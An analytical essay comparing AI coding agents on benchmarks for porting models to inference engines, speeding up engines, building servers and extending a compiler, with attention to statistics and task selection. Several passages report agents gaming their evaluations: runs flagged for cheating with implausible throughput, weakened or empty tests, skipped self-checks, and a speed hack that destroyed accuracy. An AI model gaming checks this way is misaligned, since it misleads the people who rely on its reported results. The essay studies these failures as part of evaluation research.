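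Sol shares first place overall, but enablement is its worst family. Sonnet shares first place at enablement but is below average at caching and distributed execution. Sonnet ranks well above Sol at enablement, while Sol ranks above Sonnet in each of the other five families.

If each model's 36 enablement attempts were independent, the 22-point gap between Sonnet and Sol would have a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could just about be chance. If three attempts at the same task tell us no more than one would, the margin is about 38 points. (Comparing the two models task by task could narrow it somewhat.)

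The reversal is slightly better supported than the gap. Sonnet trails Sol by 21 points on the other 41 tasks, so the two comparisons differ by 43 points, with a margin of error of 25 to 42 points on the same assumptions. However, this is one of the most striking of the 55 possible pairs among eleven models, so some of the difference is probably luck. Luna's first place at distributed execution is even weaker evidence, since it passed 8 of 12 attempts and Sol passed 7.

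Across all eleven models, the correlation between a model's enablement score and its score on the other 41 tasks is about 0.7. Among the six best models overall, it is about −0.2. Some of that drop is inevitable because the six models' scores vary so little. Even so, enablement scores can separate Opus from Inkling S, which passed 14% of its attempts, but they can't rank the leaders.

The difficulties of inference work may also matter less in ordinary software. Williams and colleagues found a 21-point drop in pass rates on GPU tasks that check information kept between operations, but only small gaps on SGLang's CPU tasks and on DeepSWE's general software tasks. A model that struggles to keep a GPU cache consistent might therefore handle stored data well in another kind of program.

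### The same models on a wider range of AI infrastructure

Sonnet's strong result at enablement doesn't carry over to a second benchmark. *Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 85 tasks from software for training and running language models. In 55 of them, the agent has to complete or speed up a single kernel. Another 20 need changes across several files. The remaining 10 give only a goal, such as making a whole workload faster, so the agent has to find out what is slowing it down.

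Opus came first with 36.5%, less than half its score on SGLang, but the scoring is much harsher. A new feature earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. For speed, the agent has to beat the reference solution. If the reference makes the program *r* times as fast and the agent makes it *s* times as fast, the agent earns

min(1, ln(*s*/*r*) / ln *r*) when *s* > *r*, and 0 otherwise.

If the reference doubles the speed, an agent that also doubles it scores zero. Tripling the speed earns 0.58, and quadrupling it earns full marks. An agent can therefore do plenty of competent work and still get a low score.

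Five models appear in both benchmarks. The two SGLang columns are pass rates, and the other three are scores on Φ-Bench.

| Model | SGLang: enablement | SGLang: other tasks | Φ-Bench: multi-file changes | Φ-Bench: open goals | Φ-Bench: inference and serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 76% | 21.6% | 62.9% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 62% | 13.5% | 22.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 83% | 14.0% | 40.3% | 21.8% |
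| Kimi K3 | 50% | 68% | 19.6% | 56.4% | 30.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 53% | 13.7% | 25.1% | 19.2% |

Sonnet is joint first at enablement but last of the five at inference and serving, where Kimi K3 leads. The multi-file tasks are the closest in form to a port, but there are only 20 of them, so the half-point differences between Sonnet, Sol and GLM-5.2 are not meaningful. The software around the models also differed, with Sol running in Codex and the others in Claude Code, whereas the SGLang scores come from one plain scaffold. Still, if adding models to an engine measured broad skill at inference engineering, Sonnet should have done better at inference and serving.

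All eight models did worse on the multi-file tasks than on single kernels. To see what else separated strong models from weak ones, Ding and colleagues studied three models' attempts at one of the open-ended tasks, which was to train a model under a fixed computing budget. Opus tested ideas in small local runs before submitting them. When one change seemed to slow training, Opus found that the change had forced the software to recompile, reran the comparison fairly, and kept it. DeepSeek V4 Pro wasted a submission on a model whose checkpoint wouldn't load. This is only one task, but frequent small checks would help with a port too.

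### Speeding up existing engine code

Making an engine faster is a different job from adding a model to it, even when both involve the same files. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 speed improvements from vLLM and 15 from SGLang. For each one, the agent received the code from before the change and a description of the bottleneck, and had two hours to remove it. The researchers then tested the agent's code with the benchmark that the human developers had used.

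An agent's attempt counted as a "true success" only if its code was no more than 5% worse than the human version on that benchmark and a language model judged that the agent had worked on the right part of the engine.

| Agent | Model | True success on vLLM | True success on SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 27% |
| TRAE-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 80% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 21% | 80% |
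| TRAE-Agent | GPT-5 | 18% | 87% |

The best and worst agents on vLLM swapped places on SGLang. This reversal also appears in the benchmark results alone, so it doesn't depend on the judge. It also isn't simply a difference between models, since Sonnet 4.5 ran in both Claude Code and TRAE-Agent. Nangia and colleagues noticed that Claude Code usually looked for its own solution, while the others more often found the same one as the human developers. The developers' approach worked better on SGLang. SGLang had 15 tasks, so each task changes the success rate by almost 7 percentage points, but the gap between Claude Code's 4 successes and the others' 12 or 13 is still large.

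These are 2025 models, so today's would probably score higher. But their ranking reversed between vLLM and SGLang, even though the two do the same job and have similar interfaces, so rankings on ports may not carry over between engines either. Nearly everything known about how leading models compare at adding support to a server engine comes from SGLang alone.

The agents usually worked in the right part of the engine. In 82 of the 156 attempts on vLLM, they changed the right part but their code was slower than the human version or didn't run. Only 18 attempts failed because the agent worked in the wrong place. In many of the failed phone ports, by contrast, agents overlooked whole parts of the engine. The task description in *ISO-Bench* identifies the bottleneck, which removes much of the searching that a port requires.

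Another 12 attempts on vLLM were fast enough even though the agent had changed something unrelated to the bottleneck. Some such improvements may be fine, but a speed test alone would also have passed a harmful one. TRAE-Agent sped up a model called Bamba-9B by writing fixed array sizes into the code, and the model's accuracy fell from 32% to zero.

### Building a server, with or without an existing engine

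An agent can do well at running a model without writing engine code. In *InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026), an agent has two hours and one H100 GPU to build the fastest server it can for Mistral-7B, a small language model. It can use an existing engine, change one or write its own. Four scenarios measure the delay before the first token, the time for each later token, the number of requests served under heavy load, and a mixture of all three. The server must keep at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions, and an AI judge looks for cheating.

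The researchers ran 15 agents three times on each scenario. They measured speed relative to a simple PyTorch server and averaged the scenarios.

| Method | Average speed relative to simple PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Automated search over vLLM's settings | 11.5× |
| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code) | 8.1× |
| vLLM with default settings | 4.1× |
| SGLang with default settings | 3.9× |

The best agent beat the default engines but lost to a conventional search program that tried different settings for the same two hours. Agents had plenty of ideas. In 96% of runs they mentioned compressing the weights, for example. But 94% of the final servers used vLLM, and in the median run the agent tried just one set of non-default options. Under heavy load, every agent averaged below vLLM's defaults.

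Agents also lost good results. Claude Opus 4.6's final servers averaged 3.9×, but keeping the best valid server from each run would have raised that to 7.8×. Some models did much better when they were told to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time and save the last 15 minutes for checking. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 2.3× to 8.6× with these instructions, mainly because 11 of its 12 runs produced a valid server, up from 5. The same discipline matters for a port, but the work here was mostly choosing settings, while a port is mostly writing code.

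At the other extreme, agents can write the whole engine. In *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents built serving systems that each run one model on one kind of hardware. One agent plans the next step, another writes code, another checks accuracy, and another measures speed. They work from a reference implementation, an accuracy test and a library of notes about existing engines.

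On Llama 3.1 8B, which existing engines run very well, the agents' code roughly matched vLLM after 60 rounds and 25 hours. The gains were larger on models that general engines fit badly. On Olmo-Hybrid, which mixes ordinary and linear attention, the agents' code failed the accuracy test in the first six rounds but eventually processed 3.45 times as many tokens per second as vLLM on requests that began with the same long text. The agents also got Show-o2, which generates both text and images, running on a laptop and on a server GPU. Neither vLLM nor its multimodal version supports that model.

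The checks were essential. When Kamahori and colleagues gave all the roles to one agent, it repeatedly skipped its own accuracy and speed tests. After 35 hours it had reached only 617 tokens per second, compared with about 10,000 for the full system.

Writing a new engine frees the agents from a major constraint of adding a model to an existing one. The new program only has to run one model, so the agents can arrange everything around it. Kamahori and colleagues also gave the agents existing vLLM code to start from, which helped with Olmo-Hybrid, a model vLLM already supported. For Show-o2 and the speech model Moonshine, which vLLM did not support, the agents worked around the existing structure instead of making deep changes to it. That produces a working server, but not a patch that vLLM's maintainers would want. An agent could therefore be good at building engines and still be poor at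 day-zero support.

### Adding features to a compiler

Compiler work resembles porting in that a new part has to fit into machinery that many other parts use. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) contains 199 tasks for Scorch, a PyTorch-compatible framework that compiles operations on arrays, including arrays that are mostly zeros. Most tasks involve adding a feature, such as a storage format or a way to reorganize loops. Language models drafted nearly all the task descriptions, and the researchers inspected them.

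Seven agents passed between 22.1% and 64.8% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed the most, followed by GPT-5.5 in Codex with 58.8%. As on SGLang, the ranking depended on the type of task. Claude passed 95% of the storage-format tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 55%, but GPT-5.5 led by 61% to 43% on tasks involving the runtime.

Claude's result on a task also barely predicted GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 passed 60% of the tasks that Claude passed and 56% of those that Claude failed. Some of this mismatch is chance, because each agent tried each task only once. But it suggests that a single port, or even a handful, could easily favour one of two equally good models.

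Both agents failed 31 tasks. Many of these required changes to the compiler's core, such as a new transformation of its internal code or a number type that every stage has to handle. The agents were better at making additions that fitted the existing structure. The same distinction probably applies to inference engines. A conventional model fits the existing classes, while Kimi K3 required a change to vLLM's cache manager. A test that used mostly conventional models would provide little evidence of an agent's ability to redesign an engine.

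The pass rates need careful interpretation, though. The graders ran Scorch's existing tests and the tests the agent had written, but no hidden tests of the new feature. An agent could therefore misunderstand the request, write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and pass. Yan and Kjolstad used two language models to check for empty or weakened tests and similar tricks. These checkers found few in most agents' work, but flagged 17% of the runs they could judge for Qwen3-Coder, the lowest-scoring model. Agents were also instructed not to run the test suite, which is unusual in software development and may have lowered the scores.

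### What open-ended goals add, and what they cost

A port either passes or fails, so the test stops being informative once every good model passes. Asking for the fastest possible program leaves room for improvement and makes the agent decide what is worth trying. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested 16 agents on speeding up 32 programs. Every agent produced correct code for at least 26 of them. GPT-6.1 Terra got all 32 right and Kimi K3 got 28, but Kimi K3 scored higher, 42.5% to 37.9%, because its programs were faster.

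A speed score is harder to interpret, though, because it depends heavily on the baseline. In *InferenceBench*, the best agent's servers were 8.1 times as fast as simple PyTorch, twice as fast as default vLLM, and 30% slower than the automated search. Kamahori and colleagues tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on AMD hardware. Their agents' engine had 2.33 times the useful throughput of a version of SGLang that they had first made to work and then tuned. When the agents spent the same 105 hours on SGLang, the engine's advantage fell to 1.37 times.

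Time budgets also affect results, but more time doesn't always help. In *InferenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 2.4× with one hour, 3.4× with two and 3.2× with eight. With more time, agents had more chances to break a working server or to cheat. By contrast, the agents in *VibeServe* needed 25 hours to catch up with vLLM, so a two-hour test would have missed most of what they could do.

An unlimited score also rewards cheating more than a pass mark does. Yeon and colleagues accepted only 117 of their 180 runs. Most of the others had broken servers or failed the accuracy check, but the judge flagged 11 for breaking the rules. One server reported 118 million tokens per second. It answered 122 of the 500 accuracy questions correctly, just above the minimum of 121.6, so it would have passed if the accuracy check had been the only safeguard. An agent can also cheat on a port, but a port only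 passes or fails, so cheating can't produce an extreme score that distorts the average.

Small differences in score are often noise. Repeated runs on *Accelerate Bench* had a standard deviation of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Testers can reduce some of the other problems by fixing the conditions in advance. Ding and colleagues allow up to 16 submissions on the larger speed tasks but only one on a kernel, because repeated feedback might help an agent exploit the timer. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) builds its tasks from official deployment recipes for vLLM, SGLang and other software, with fixed quality requirements and measured baselines. The scores still depend on which baselines and limits the testers choose.

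### How the choice of tasks changes the score

The percentages above also depend on which tasks the researchers excluded. Williams and colleagues dropped 28 SGLang candidates that were too easy and 13 that no agent had solved. They had good reason to, since such tasks do little to separate models, but it means 75% isn't the share of all SGLang work that Opus can do.

Suppose Opus would pass 95% of its attempts at the 28 easy tasks and none of its attempts at the 13 unsolved ones. The 95% is an invented figure used to illustrate the size of the effect.

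| Tasks included | Opus's score |
|---|---|
| The 53 published tasks | 75% |
| With the 28 easy tasks | 82% |
| With the 13 unsolved tasks | 61% |
| With both groups | 71% |

Even the last figure wouldn't be a success rate for SGLang work as a whole. Williams and colleagues applied the rule about unsolved tasks to only some candidates, and they excluded others because they needed several GPUs or newer hardware. A real team also does some kinds of job more often than others.

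Dropping easy tasks also exaggerates the differences between models. Opus leads Inkling S by 41 points on the published tasks. If both models could solve all 28 easy tasks that were dropped, adding them back would shrink the lead to 27 points.

Other benchmarks have different gaps. Nangia and colleagues started from more than 23,000 changes to vLLM and SGLang and kept 54. One of their filters removed every change to ten or more files, so their results give little evidence about redesigning a scheduler or a cache. Ding and colleagues cut 5,215 candidates to 85. On speed tasks, they required the reference solution to be at least 10% faster than the original code, which excludes the small improvements that make up much of everyday performance work.

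A release-day test could avoid some of this filtering. If the tester committed to having an agent try to port every new open-weight model released over six months to one engine, the results would approximate the agent's real success rate for that engine. Many of the ports would be trivial and a few might be impossible, so the test would be worse at ranking coding models. But it would measure how often an agent can do the work that actually arrives, which the filtered benchmarks can't.

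### What release-day support leaves untested

Much programming begins with a vague or contradictory request, but a port with a reference implementation doesn't require asking a customer what they meant. *τ<sup>τ</sup>-Bench* (2026) is closer to that other kind of work. An agent has to build a customer-service agent by working out the requirements from the evidence it receives and by talking to a simulated client. The score is how well the finished agent serves customers. In a comparison with other benchmarks, *τ<sup>τ</sup>-Bench* lists SWE-bench as testing neither skill, and a port from reference code doesn't test them either.

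A port also leaves out most user-facing design, because the engine already has a public interface and a good port makes the new model work through it without users having to learn anything new. An agent could do that perfectly and still design a confusing website or a programming interface that people constantly misuse. Logits can't help grade that kind of work. People usually have to try the product, and they sometimes disagree about it.

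Long-term maintenance is harder to test because a grader sees the code only once. Williams and colleagues compared the size of the agents' patches with that of human-written ones, and warn that this can't establish whether the code is maintainable or fits the engine's design. Kamahori and colleagues didn't measure the maintainability of their generated systems either. Researchers could test it by giving the finished port to a different agent or programmer, asking for a later change to the engine, and comparing the time taken with the time the same change takes on a human-written port.

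Keeping software running after release is another separate job. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents on recovering systems after failures, moving them to new infrastructure and preventing incidents from recurring. It also records whether the agent took risky actions. A mistake on a live system can take away a service that was already working, whereas a failed port normally just leaves users without support for one new model. An agent maintaining a live system therefore has to know when to leave something alone.
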